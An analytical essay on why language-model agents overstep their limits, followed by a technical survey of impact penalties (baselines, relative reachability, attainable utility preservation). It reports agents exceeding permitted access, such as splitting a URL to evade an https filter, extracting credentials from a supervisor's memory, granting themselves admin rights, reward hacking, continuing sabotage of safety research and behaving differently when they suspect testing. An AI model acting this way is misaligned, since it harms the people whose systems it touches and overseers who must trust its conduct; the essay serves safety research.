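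All of these rates are harder to interpret if models suspect they are being tested. Outside testers gave an early version of Mythos Preview a set of tasks to see whether it would sabotage safety research. It mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 per cent of runs, and when the testers asked it to tell real use from simulated use, it was right 78 per cent of the time. They warned that its clean record on those tasks might not carry over to real work. A model that expects someone to grade its caution may behave better than usual, which would make a rate like 0.3 per cent too low. Suspicion can also make a rate too high, because a model that thinks the files are fake has less reason to protect them. In the cybersecurity exercises, some models justified attacks on real companies on the grounds that they were in a simulation.

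To estimate a rate for ordinary use, someone would need to know how often ordinary tasks resemble those in the tests. For each kind of task *k*,

$$\text{rate in use} = \sum_k (\text{share of tasks of kind } k) \times (\text{chance of harm on kind } k)$$

The benchmarks estimate the second factor for a few unusual kinds of task. Suppose one ordinary task in 1,000 is like those in VeriHarm-Bench, and agents do harm on 58.2 per cent of those and none of the others. Agents would then do harm on about one task in 1,700 overall. If only one task in 100,000 were like those in the benchmark, the rate would be about one in 170,000. Companies that operate agents could estimate the shares by checking a random sample of user sessions.

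## Why language-model agents overstep

An agent that deletes a live database may have mistaken it for a test copy, assumed it had permission, or recognised that it should leave the database alone and deleted it anyway. The first cause calls for better information, the second for clearer limits, and the third for a change to the model. In theory, an incomplete goal is enough to cause such damage. But language models usually know much of what their instructions leave out, so an incomplete goal alone doesn't explain why they sometimes cause damage despite that knowledge.

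### Three causes and a test

Suppose an agent is about to delete a storage volume that holds a company's live data. A researcher pauses the run just before the deletion, adds one line to what the agent has just read, and lets it continue. The researcher repeats this many times. The line can state a fact ("this volume holds production data") or a limit ("you may not delete production volumes").

| Cause | After the fact | After the limit |
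|---|---|---|
| False belief: the agent thinks the volume holds test data | Stops | May continue, because it thinks the limit doesn't apply |
| Misjudged permission: the agent knows what the volume holds but thinks it may delete it | Continues | Stops |
| Recognised limit: the agent knows both and deletes the volume anyway | Continues | Continues |

Giving the agent better facts about the world removes only the false belief. This test doesn't cover slips, such as a misplaced quotation mark, because the agent never chose the action that caused the damage.

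Anthropic's edited reruns of its cybersecurity incidents come close to this test. Claude Opus 4.7 is the clearest case of misjudged permission. Proof that its target was a real business barely changed its behaviour, while a notice forbidding access stopped most of its activity. It raised the question of ownership or permission in only 1.5 per cent of reruns. But when Anthropic asked what the system was, the model put the chance that it belonged to a real company unconnected to the exercise at 25 per cent on average, so it had also partly recognised the limit.

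The internal research model falsely believed that the internet was a replica. When Anthropic replayed its investigation with only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, the model never attacked the targets, but it always began looking for others that might be simulated. Anthropic also asked the model 300 times whether it would go ahead if it was certain a target was real. It answered no 225 times, but in 210 of those cases it then carried on with the task, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it would do. Clear evidence corrected the false belief, but the model's drive to finish the task remained and could easily produce another one.

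Claude Mythos 5 is harder to classify. It gave up its original plan when it saw explicit confirmation in the output that the host was real, which suggests that it had held a false belief. When it saw weaker signs, it admitted that the host might be real but continued, which suggests that it recognised a risk and accepted it. Anthropic found five points at which the model saw signs of the real internet and responded by noting that its next step would work whether or not the internet was real. None of those steps was harmful, so they are weak evidence of indifference. But an agent that is 90 per cent sure its target is fake can hold a false belief and also recognise the risk that it is wrong, so it is more useful to measure how strong the evidence has to be before the agent stops.

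Without such reruns, the cause can remain unclear. Anthropic questioned the early version of Opus 4.6 but didn't rerun it with edited evidence. The model never described its surroundings as simulated, treated its targets as part of the exercise in 87 per cent of its reasoning passages, and always said it had permission when asked. It may have misunderstood who owned the systems or what the exercise allowed, and its answers are consistent with either mistake.

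The edits don't perfectly isolate the effect of facts either. A line stating that a host is on the public internet gives the agent a fact, but in an exercise that is supposed to be offline, it also suggests that the host is off limits. An agent that stops after reading the line may be responding to that suggestion rather than to the fact.

### Error or pursuit of the task?

Agents might also overstep because they are erratic and don't consistently pursue any goal. Some failures look like this. The badly quoted command that wiped a user's desktop served no purpose. Mythos 5 gave up after one query on a search that was supposed to be exhaustive. According to Anthropic, its internal activity pointed to worry about running out of tokens, the units in which models process text, although it had 2.43 million left. The internal research model was also erratic. When restarted from the point where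 it had originally stopped, it usually didn't stop.

But if the models were simply unreliable, they should err in both directions, sometimes mistaking a practice system for a real one and stopping for no reason. In the cybersecurity runs, their misreadings mostly favoured carrying on. When Anthropic replayed the internal research model's investigation, the model wrongly concluded 75 per cent of the time that the internet was simulated.

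That lean also has an innocent explanation, because the prompt had told the model that it had no internet access. The constant search for new targets is better evidence that the task was driving the behaviour, since the model kept searching after the prompt's false statement was no longer convincing. But error remains the best explanation for the script that followed links out of a folder and deleted 48,000 live files.

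### What internal activity can show

In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for a user's benefit while its internal activity represents them as transgressive, or rule-breaking. The company states this without qualification in the summary but limits it to "some cases" in the detailed findings.

As a language model produces text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic trained probes, each of which detects one concept in the activations, such as dishonesty, and ran them on every transcript during most of the model's later training. A Claude model sorted the transcripts with the highest scores, and staff read the most worrying ones. Another Claude model then examined the worrying transcripts with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns the activations at one point in a text into a short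 description. This second Claude model looked for places where the description didn't match the written reasoning of the model being trained.

In one test, Mythos 5 needed figures from a public web page, but its instructions prohibited direct internet access and a filter rejected its first attempt. The model wrote, "Let me just try to see if the network is actually reachable". Its next command split the web address into pieces so that the filter would not detect "https://". For those pieces, the tool produced the description "a deliberate partial-URL hack to bypass the https:// filter".

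The command is strong evidence by itself, since splitting "https" in two was almost certainly deliberate. The description adds less than it seems to. Anthropic warns that the tool can hallucinate and that its output shows only which concepts the model associates with its situation. The description also identifies the trick without indicating that the model regarded it as wrong. Because the search concentrated on worrying transcripts and looked for mismatches, it can't show how often such mismatches occur.

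Changing a model's activations is a better test than describing them because it can show whether they affect what the model does. Anthropic changed activations in early versions of Claude Mythos Preview using features, which are patterns of activity that researchers label by the kinds of text that trigger them. In one session, a user asked the model to submit a signed code change, but the model lacked the signing credentials. After the user objected that it had done this before, the model searched the computer for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active during the search. Anthropic concluded that the model registered the actions as unsafe or over a boundary, but found no clear evidence that it knew they were wrong.

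Weakening this feature reduced the search for credentials, because the model no longer considered the risky method and used ordinary ones. Strengthening it also reduced the search, because the model more often called the task unsafe and refused. In some other sessions, a moderate increase made the bad action more likely and a larger one made it less likely. So the effect of a feature for rule-breaking depends on its strength. A weak signal may make the model consider the forbidden option, while a strong one triggers a refusal. This is consistent with agents overstepping because they register a limit too weakly to stop.

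The labels on a model's internal features can also mislead. When a safety check stopped Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous setting into a script, the model planned to leave a gap where the user could add the setting later. Features labeled as evasion and policy violation were active, but descriptions of the model's internal activity indicated that it considered this solution legitimate. If so, the model represented that it was getting around a check but misjudged what it was allowed to do.

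Agents may sometimes overstep without giving much thought to their limits. Anthropic cut off real coding sessions just before a destructive action and changed the model's internal activity as it continued. Adding patterns associated with being peaceful or relaxed made the model deliberate less and take destructive actions more often. Adding patterns for caution or perfectionism had the opposite effect. The model may have had everything it needed to recognize the danger but acted without considering it.

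Agents' written reasoning sometimes gives clearer evidence than any of these tools. Mythos 5 once wrote, "This is working around a network sandbox", before disguising the destination of a web request to get past a restriction. OpenAI's agents likewise wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task before joining the attack. Together with the actions that followed, such statements are the best evidence that agents sometimes recognise a limit and cross it. Anthropic found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the model responses it monitored.

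### Tasks with no permitted solution

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. If a fault in the task makes the intended solution impossible, a workaround that passes the check still gets full marks, while an honest report of failure usually gets none.

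A simple model shows the effect. Let *p* be the chance that the agent uses the workaround, *w* the reward for doing so, and *h* the reward for honestly reporting failure. If a single number *θ* controls *p* through the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve, training changes *θ* in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\big[p\,w+(1-p)\,h\big]=p(1-p)(w-h)$$

Whenever *w* is larger than *h*, training pushes the agent towards the workaround, even if it is rare at first. The push is tiny when *p* is, so a weak model that almost never finds the workaround learns little from it. A more capable model finds it more often and learns it faster. Giving honest failure the higher reward reverses the push, but telling the agent to be honest doesn't.

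OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident gives real examples of agents being rewarded for overstepping. One training task told an agent to publish a post on a test website with a particular "updated" time, but the website offered no way to set it. The agent explored the machine, discovered that its browser had full administrative rights, used them to give itself the same rights, and changed the time directly. It received a positive reward. Another agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a way to write files to where the library was stored, copied the original, and earned a reward for a perfect match.

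In a similar training task, Mythos Preview had to delete files, but a bug had removed the deletion tool. The model emptied the files instead, which counted as a valid solution. According to Anthropic, a feature linked to guilt and shame was active while the model considered emptying them. The company worries that rewarding a model for ignoring a limit it represents as morally important could teach it to ignore other limits.

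OpenAI acknowledges that developers often want an agent to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable ones during training. For example, searching the web for a known fix is good engineering in some tasks and cheating in others. If training rewards the search in both cases, the agent has little incentive to learn the difference.

The habit can persist after training. Anthropic tests models on computer tasks that it has made impossible, such as forwarding an email that doesn't exist. An overeager agent writes the missing email itself and sends it, when it should report the problem. Mythos 5 took such workarounds slightly more often than Mythos Preview or Opus 4.8, whether the instructions encouraged or discouraged them. Instructions that discouraged workarounds still made them less frequent.

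### Why long runs make it worse

Before the Hugging Face attack, the agents mostly discussed the 198 of 898 exercises that no OpenAI model had solved. According to OpenAI's figures, each of these was about 47 times as likely to come up on the agents' improvised message board as each of the others. Some of the 198 may be possible but very difficult, though a task an agent can't solve affects it in much the same way as an impossible one.

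Agents were also more likely to join the message board when OpenAI allowed them to reason for longer. This doesn't have to mean that they became more willing to overstep. If an agent has a fixed chance *q* of overstepping at each step, the chance that it does so at least once in *n* steps is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If each step independently has a one in 1,000 chance of causing an accident, the chance of at least one accident is about 10 per cent over 100 steps and 63 per cent over 1,000. An agent that kept working for more steps would therefore cause more accidents on average, even if its character never changed.

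Some evidence suggests that willingness to overstep also grows. Reminders about scope soon lost their effect on Mythos 5 as it continued with its plan, which Anthropic calls a "momentum effect". The Mythos 5 card also describes tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute started models partway through a run where an agent had already begun to undermine safety research. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage in 14 per cent of cases, compared with 2 per cent for Mythos Preview and 1 per cent for Opus 4.8.

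A history of harmful actions isn't always enough to make a model choose another. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tested 17 models on 100 short scenarios. In each one, the model reads that it has already taken three harmful steps, such as buying a leaked exam paper and studying from it, and then chooses one of four actions, two safe and two unsafe. With neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never chose an unsafe action. When one added sentence required them to act consistently with the earlier strategy, they chose unsafe actions 91 to 98 per cent of the time. When the three earlier steps were safe, no model given the same sentence chose an unsafe action more than 8 per cent of the time.

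These results seem to conflict with the momentum effect, but the settings were very different. Rodríguez Salgado wrote the harmful history, listed the safe choices plainly, and turned off the models' reasoning where possible. Mythos 5 had its own long record of plans and partial successes, and no list of safe options. A difficult task may also have the same effect as the added sentence, because the instruction to find an answer encourages the agent to continue with its current plan. This is a guess, but it would explain why a model that chooses safely in a short test can persist with a harmful plan over hundreds of steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, however, took an unsafe action in 76 per cent of the scenarios even with neutral instructions.

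### A model trained to reward hack

The closest thing to an experiment on the role of training is Anthropic's test of a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained on tasks that encourage reward hacking. Anthropic put the model in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. It gave the model a hacking exercise that could not be completed honestly and told it that exploiting an unrelated weakness would not count. The model could get the answer only by breaking into a simulated software server and then into a simulated Hugging Face. Anthropic made the break-ins easy so that the result would depend more on the model's willingness than on its skill.

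The altered model attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38 per cent of runs (margin of error about 26 to 52 per cent). Eight production models, including Mythos 5, never did. This is good evidence that training on reward hacks can make a model cross a limit stated in its instructions, but it doesn't show that reward hacking explains what production models did in the real incidents. Mythos 5 never attacked in this simulation but did severe harm in 82 per cent of runs in another, so its problem was not simply a weaker form of what Anthropic had trained into the altered model. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason some models try to escape their test environments more than others, but it has not confirmed this.

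### Where the companies' findings conflict

OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning from its training runs and found that cheating rose during the runs behind the Hugging Face incident. Out-of-bounds probing of the training environment also rose over part of one run, and the agents received rewards for it. This supports the simple explanation that training rewarded overstepping and the models learned to do it.

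Anthropic found no such rise in biased reasoning. Its classifier flagged about 2 to 4 per cent of training episodes as ones in which a model recognised a constraint, argued its way around it and acted against it. The rate fell from 3.4 to 2.0 per cent during Mythos 5's training and from 4.1 to 2.1 per cent during Mythos Preview's, and stayed roughly level for three other models. The most common argument, found in 42 per cent of Mythos 5's flagged episodes, was that the tests would not check for a violation. Anthropic infers that its training doesn't consistently encourage the behaviour.

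The findings conflict partly because OpenAI and Anthropic measured different things. OpenAI looked for cheating and probing, while Anthropic looked for excuses, and a model can learn to probe without writing an excuse first. Severity can also change while the overall rate stays level. In one run, OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as common overall, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data they should not have shared, rose sharply.

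Some of Anthropic's earlier evidence is closer to OpenAI's. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview before and after its later training, and found that cheating on tasks and overeager actions were more common afterwards, while destructive actions were modestly less common. Staff traced some unwanted behaviours to training data that rewarded something very similar. Many of the behaviours were already present before that training, so rewards can't be their only source.

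Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. One possible cause is that many training tasks use simulated environments, which may lead a model to assume it is in a simulation whenever it is unsure. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that the website or application was fake. Once, it used a colleague's credit card to buy a ticket because it was in a "sandbox anyway". It was in a sandbox, but a model that learns this excuse may also use it when the credit card is real.

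A second possible cause is that the training left something out. Anthropic had built exercises in which the model met a legitimate obstacle and earned a reward only for accepting failure, which makes *h* larger than *w*. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these exercises and one without. It released the one without, partly because staff found it more usable and partly because there was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy.

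Anthropic later took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it further on a wider set of such exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, the midway copy averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the new version about 2.8. The comparison may favour the new version, because Anthropic built the 12 test scenarios to draw biased reasoning out of models including the released Mythos 5. But the difference is large enough to suggest that developers can reduce the behaviour without first finding its cause.

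## Penalties for impact and how they are calculated

The exercises that reduced Mythos 5's biased reasoning each dealt with a particular kind of obstacle. Researchers who study agents with reward functions had earlier proposed a more general remedy, the impact penalty, which reduces an agent's reward in proportion to how much it has changed the world. Nobody can list everything an agent should leave alone, so the penalty uses a single number for the amount of change instead.

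Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general form that covers most proposals. In slightly simplified notation, it is

$$r_{\text{total}}(s_t) = r(s_t) - \lambda \, d(s_t, b_t)$$

Here *s*<sub>t</sub> is the state of the world after *t* steps, and *r* is the reward function that the designer wrote. The baseline, *b*<sub>t</sub>, is the state to compare *s*<sub>t</sub> with, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The deviation measure, *d*, turns the difference between the two states into a number. The scale, λ (lambda), sets how many points of reward the agent loses for each unit of deviation. The agent ignores its impact if λ is zero, but does nothing if λ is very large, because almost any useful action changes something.

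Lindner and colleagues describe a penalty on large changes as a coarse approximation of what the designer wants. It is a reasonable first guess if people like their surroundings the way they are, but it will be wrong when a large change is harmless or a small one is terrible.

### An early version

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave an early abstract treatment of the idea. They had in mind a very powerful AI with a simple goal, such as filtering the spam from somebody's account, which it could achieve by shutting down the internet. They proposed that it should maximise

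$$U = u - \mu R$$

where *u* is the score for the goal, *R* is a measure of impact, and *μ* plays the part of λ. They put an upper limit on *u*, at a level the AI could nearly reach without much difficulty, and no limit on *R*. Without the limit on *u*, the AI might accept an enormous penalty in exchange for an even larger gain on its goal.

Their baseline is a world in which nobody managed to switch the AI on. To give this a definite probability, they imagine sending the activation signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI then compares how the future is likely to go if the signal arrives and if it doesn't.

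Comparing the two futures atom by atom would be useless, since every action moves atoms. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest describing the world by millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI could hardly take over the world without disturbing some of them. One version of the penalty is

$$R = \max_{w} \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|$$

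where *V*<sub>w</sub> is the list of values that the variables have in world *w*, *X* means that the AI is on, and ¬*X* means that it is off. This formula has a weakness. With a billion variables, any exact combination of values is extremely unlikely whether the AI is on or off, so even the largest difference could be tiny after the AI had changed a great deal. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of the formula could also work.

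They also suggest taking a large set of possible goals and checking whether switching the AI on makes much difference to how well any of them is achieved. Attainable utility preservation, which has since become one of the main deviation measures, is similar.

### What to compare the world with

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. This works if only the agent changes things. Otherwise, the agent also loses points for changes that other people make, which gives it a reason to prevent them. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, and built a small simulated sushi restaurant to demonstrate it. A conveyor belt carries a dish one square further after each of the agent's moves, and a customer at the end of the belt eats it. The agent earns its reward by reaching a goal square, and it can get there in the same number of moves whether or not it takes the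 dish off the belt on the way.

After the customer eats the sushi, no future state of the restaurant can contain it. The world now has fewer options than it had at the start, and the agent loses points even though it didn't cause the loss. Taking the dish away from the customer avoids the penalty and requires no extra moves, so even a very small λ can make the agent do it. An agent tidying a shared folder would have a similar reason to stop colleagues from deleting their own files.

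Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, turned this into an exact test. Set the reward for the task to zero, so that the agent's score depends only on the term for side effects. Let *W*<sub>π</sub> be the total the agent then expects from a policy π, and let π′ be the policy of doing nothing. The agent has an incentive to interfere if

$$W_{\pi}(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0) \quad \text{for some policy } \pi$$

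An agent with no task should have no reason to act. If it scores higher by acting than by doing nothing, the side-effect term is rewarding something the designer didn't ask for.

They apply the test to a world with just two states, which can stand for the sushi before and after the customer eats it. The agent earns points for being able to carry out possible future tasks, with no baseline. If it discounts the future by 1 per cent a step, it scores higher by preventing the meal unless tasks that need the second state are at least 100 times as likely as tasks that need the first. Under almost any ordinary guess about future tasks, this agent would therefore stop the customer from eating the sushi.

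The problem disappears when the penalty compares the actual world with one where the agent did nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent loses no points for it. But this baseline gives the agent an incentive to undo its own good work, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In their example, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline at every later step.

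Suppose the penalty for this deviation is one point per step, and the run lasts 20 steps. An agent that earns 50 points by rescuing the vase at the start and then leaves it alone ends with about 30. If it instead puts the vase straight back on the belt and lets it break, it keeps nearly all 50. An agent that repaired a company's failing backups could have the same reason to break them again once it had collected its reward.

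*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a baseline that removes this incentive. It compares the result of each action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that step only. The agent is penalized once for taking the vase off the belt, at the same step as it earns the reward. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase where it is, so the agent can keep it safe without further penalty. Krakovna and colleagues adopted a variant of this baseline in a revised version of their paper. To capture effects that appear only some steps after an action, the calculation must also predict how the state after the action and the state after doing nothing would each develop if the agent did nothing further.

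The one-step baseline also removes good reasons for an agent to undo its own actions. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. The agent loses points for the vase when it opens the door, because the extra calculation predicts the breakage. Once the door is open, the baseline includes a broken vase, so the agent gets no points back for closing the door and has no reason to do so. Under the baseline of inaction since the start, the vase would still be standing, so the agent would avoid losing points by closing the door.

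Saving the vase on the belt was the purpose of the task, while opening the door was only a means to get to the shop. An agent should undo the harmful effects of its means but not the result the task was meant to achieve. Neither inaction baseline makes this distinction, since one encourages both kinds of undoing and the other encourages neither.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest measuring impact against a baseline in which the agent has done nothing since the start, and having the designer reward every state in which the task is complete. The agent would then lose more reward by putting the vase back than it would avoid in penalties. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent undoing might also make the agent ignore other side effects of the finished state. Many tasks have no single point of completion. An agent that keeps earning reward after it has finished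 also has a reason to avoid being switched off. They conclude that the problem is unsolved. The proposal also relies on the designer to say which effects are part of the task, though that is much easier than listing everything the agent should leave alone.

### How to measure the difference

The deviation measures in these papers mostly start from reachability, which is how easily the agent can get from one state to another. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state *y* from state *x* as

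$$\text{reach}(x, y) = \max_{\pi} \, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_{\pi}(x,y)}\right]$$

where *N*<sub>π</sub> is the number of steps the agent takes to get from *x* to *y* under policy π, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and one that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If γ is exactly 1, distance doesn't matter, and reachability is simply the highest chance of ever getting there. This undiscounted version ignores any change that the agent could reverse, however slowly.

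The unreachability measure uses only the path back to the baseline:

$$d_{\text{UR}}(s_t, b_t) = 1 - \text{reach}(s_t, b_t)$$

Unreachability measures how hard it would be to return exactly to the baseline state, and its maximum is 1. If the baseline is the starting state, a single irreversible action raises the measure to 1, where it stays however much more damage the agent does. The one-step baseline makes a new comparison at every step, so another irreversible action adds another point to the total penalty. But breaking a hundred vases in one action still adds no more than breaking one.

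In an example from the 2020 paper, an agent has to collect coins in a room where boxes stand in the way. Each coin disappears when the agent picks it up, so after the first coin the agent can never restore the starting state. If its only protection against side effects is a reward for being able to return to that state, it has now lost the reward permanently. It then takes the fastest route to the remaining coins, pushing the boxes against the walls, where nobody can move them away again.

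The same fault appears in a test world from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. A box blocks the agent's way to a goal worth 50 points, and each move takes off 1 point. On the quickest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it is stuck for good. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and could later push it back. A hidden score, which the agent never receives, takes off 10 points if the box ends up in a corner and 5 if it ends up against a wall. But even the push to the right is strictly irreversible, because pushing the box back leaves the agent on the other side of it. Unreachability is therefore 1 on both routes, so the penalty can't affect which one the agent takes.

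Krakovna and colleagues' alternative is relative reachability:

$$d_{\text{RR}}(s_t, b_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(\text{reach}(b_t, s) - \text{reach}(s_t, s),\; 0\big)$$

*S* is the set of all possible states, and |*S*| is the number of them. The formula calculates how much harder each state has become to reach than it would have been from the baseline, and averages these losses. In the undiscounted version, if the result of every action is certain, this average is the share of states that the agent has put permanently out of reach. Pushing the box into the corner rules out every state in which the box is anywhere else, while pushing it to the right rules out far fewer.

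They use the example of a world with two vases, which has four possible states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. While both vases are intact, the agent can reach all four states. After it breaks the first vase, it can reach only the two states in which that vase is broken, so the penalty is one half.

If the agent in their example also breaks the second vase, one more state becomes unreachable and the penalty rises to three quarters. With more vases, each breakage halves the number of states that are still reachable, so the penalty after *k* breakages is 1 − 2<sup>−*k*</sup>. An agent that breaks a hundred vases therefore gets less than twice the penalty of an agent that breaks one, and the tenth vase adds less than a thousandth. The relative reachability penalty grows with the damage, unlike the unreachability penalty, but it gives an agent that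 has already broken several things little reason to spare the rest. Giving some states more weight than others, which Krakovna and colleagues suggest for other reasons, might help.

Why should anyone care about the number of reachable states? The 2020 paper gives a reason, which is that people may want the agent to do something else later in the same place. Suppose that the next task is to reach some state picked at random, and that the agent earns points now for how quickly it could do so, but only up to the speed it would have managed if it had done nothing. If the state is *n* steps away from the agent's actual position and *n*′ steps away from the baseline, the agent earns min(γ<sup>*n*</sup>, γ<sup>*n*′</sup>). The penalty for that state under relative reachability is

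$$\gamma^{n'} - \min(\gamma^{n}, \gamma^{n'})$$

If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing from the start, the agent can't change γ<sup>*n*′</sup>, so maximising its points is equivalent to minimising the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues prove that an agent with this term has no incentive to interfere, provided that the results of its actions are deterministic.

### Counting goals instead of states

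A state is a poor unit of value, because people want to do things with the world and not just to reach particular arrangements of it. Turner and colleagues' method, attainable utility preservation, therefore measures how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of spare goals that have nothing to do with its task. The penalty for taking action *a* in state *s* is

$$\frac{\sum_i \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

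*Q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*, *a*) is the highest score the agent could expect on spare goal *i* if it took action *a* now and then pursued only that goal. ∅ means doing nothing. The numerator adds up the changes, and the denominator scales them by how much the agent could have achieved on all the spare goals anyway. Multiplying the result by λ gives the number of points to subtract.

An agent that deletes the photographs from a laptop might have the following scores on three invented spare goals.

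| Spare goal | Score after doing nothing | Score after deleting the photographs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print the photographs | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Install a large game | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Send an email | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | | 15 |

The penalty is 15/20, or 0.75. A version that counted only losses would give 10/20, or 0.5, since installing the game has become easier.

Turner and colleagues penalise the agent for making things easier as well as harder, even when freeing space was the task, because people must remain able to correct the agent. Suppose that they are about to switch it off because its goal is wrong. An agent that has been switched off can't pursue any goal, so disabling the switch increases its score on nearly all of them. The agent would incur no penalty for this if only losses counted, but counting gains makes the penalty large. Counting gains also helps when an agent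 gives itself administrator rights, which a penalty for lost options can miss because the agent has gained options. However, it also penalises useful improvements, so the agent may achieve less.

The spare goals can be random. Turner and colleagues generated 30 by giving every state in a small test world a random value between 0 and 1, and found that five were enough for good behaviour, even though none described what the designer wanted. Their explanation is that being able to achieve one goal tends to go along with being able to achieve others. Breaking expensive factory equipment, for example, makes it harder to manufacture almost anything. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) reports that one spare goal was often enough to reduce side effects in larger simulated worlds.

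Relative reachability is close to a special case of this method. In that case, each state has one spare goal, worth 1 point for reaching that state and nothing otherwise, and the penalty counts only losses.

### A worked example

Imagine a world with 12 states, in which reaching the goal pays 100 points and each step costs 1. A short route takes 4 steps, but one of them makes 4 of the 12 states unreachable for good. A safe route takes 6 steps and leaves every state reachable. Reaching the goal doesn't rule out any states by itself. The penalty uses undiscounted relative reachability with the one-step inaction baseline, so the agent loses points only for permanent losses, and only at the step that causes them. The two routes score

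$$\text{short: } 100 - 4 - \lambda \cdot \tfrac{4}{12} = 96 - \tfrac{\lambda}{3} \qquad\qquad \text{safe: } 100 - 6 = 94$$

The safe route scores 94 and the short route scores 96 − λ/3, so the agent takes the safe route when λ is greater than 6. For example, the short route scores 95 at λ = 3, so the agent takes it, but it scores only 93 at λ = 9.

λ also has an upper limit. If the short route were the only one, and the agent could decline the task for a score of 0, it would decline once λ exceeded 288. With any value between 6 and 288, the agent therefore takes a detour when one exists and still finishes the task when none does. That range is wide, but a designer may not know enough to find it. The lower limit would rise to 24 if the short route destroyed 1 state instead of 4, and to 6,000 if it destroyed 4 states out of 12,000, because the measure averages the loss over all the states.

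The right value of λ also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is inaction since the start, the agent would be penalized again at every step while the states remained lost. If it did the damage on the second of its four steps, it would be penalized three times and the short route would score 96 − λ, so the agent would take the safe route if λ exceeded 2.

Suppose that the longer route also includes one irreversible step, which, like the careful push of the box, makes a single state unreachable. Relative reachability then gives the short route a score of 96 − λ/3 and the longer route 94 − λ/12, so the agent takes the longer route once λ exceeds 8. Unreachability gives them 96 − λ and 94 − λ, so the short route scores two points higher whatever λ is.

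### Results in small test worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baseline and measure in the sushi, vase and box worlds. They trained each agent for 10,000 runs and averaged the results over 20 repetitions. The table shows the bad behaviour that each combination produced.

| Measure | Starting state | Inaction since the start | One-step inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Corners the box | Corners the box; also puts the vase back if discounted | Corners the box |
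| Relative reachability | Takes the sushi | Puts the vase back, unless undiscounted and counting only losses | None |
| Attainable utility | Takes the sushi | Puts the vase back, though not always if counting only losses | None |

Relative reachability and attainable utility both avoided all three bad behaviours when the baseline was one-step inaction. Undiscounted relative reachability also avoided them with inaction since the start as the baseline, as long as it counted only losses. The agent could still put the vase back on the belt after taking it off, so it was not penalised for taking it off and had nothing to undo.

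With unreachability as the penalty and the starting state as baseline, the agent in this experiment left the sushi alone, but only by accident. The belt never returns to its starting position, so the penalty was at its maximum whatever the agent did and couldn't influence its behavior. The Alignment Forum post *designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* says this combination passes "for the wrong reason".

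An agent with no penalty already behaved well in two of the three worlds. On a scale from 0 (bad behaviour) to 1 (desired behaviour), it scored 0.8 in the sushi world, 0.98 in the vase world and 0 in the box world. The sushi and vase worlds therefore test whether a penalty introduces new harm, and only the box world tests whether it prevents harm.

Krakovna and colleagues also chose λ separately for each penalty in each world, by trying eight values from 0.1 to 300 and keeping the one that gave the best hidden score. A designer would not have this score in practice. This makes the failures more convincing than the successes. The agent with the unreachability penalty cornered the box even with the best λ, but the successes show only that a good value exists. In the 2020 paper they used a more realistic rule and took the highest value that still let the agent finish its task. Turner and colleagues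 similarly suggest lowering λ until the agent becomes useful, so that any mistakes along the way come from too much caution.

With that rule, an agent that earned points for possible future tasks, measured against a baseline of doing nothing from the start, caused no side effects or interference in any world where an exact calculation was feasible. Without the baseline, it took the sushi every time. In the coin world with two boxes, an agent that earned points only for being able to return to the start spoiled both boxes, as did an agent with no protection. With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory, but a learned approximation spoiled about one box per run, compared with three for an unprotected agent.

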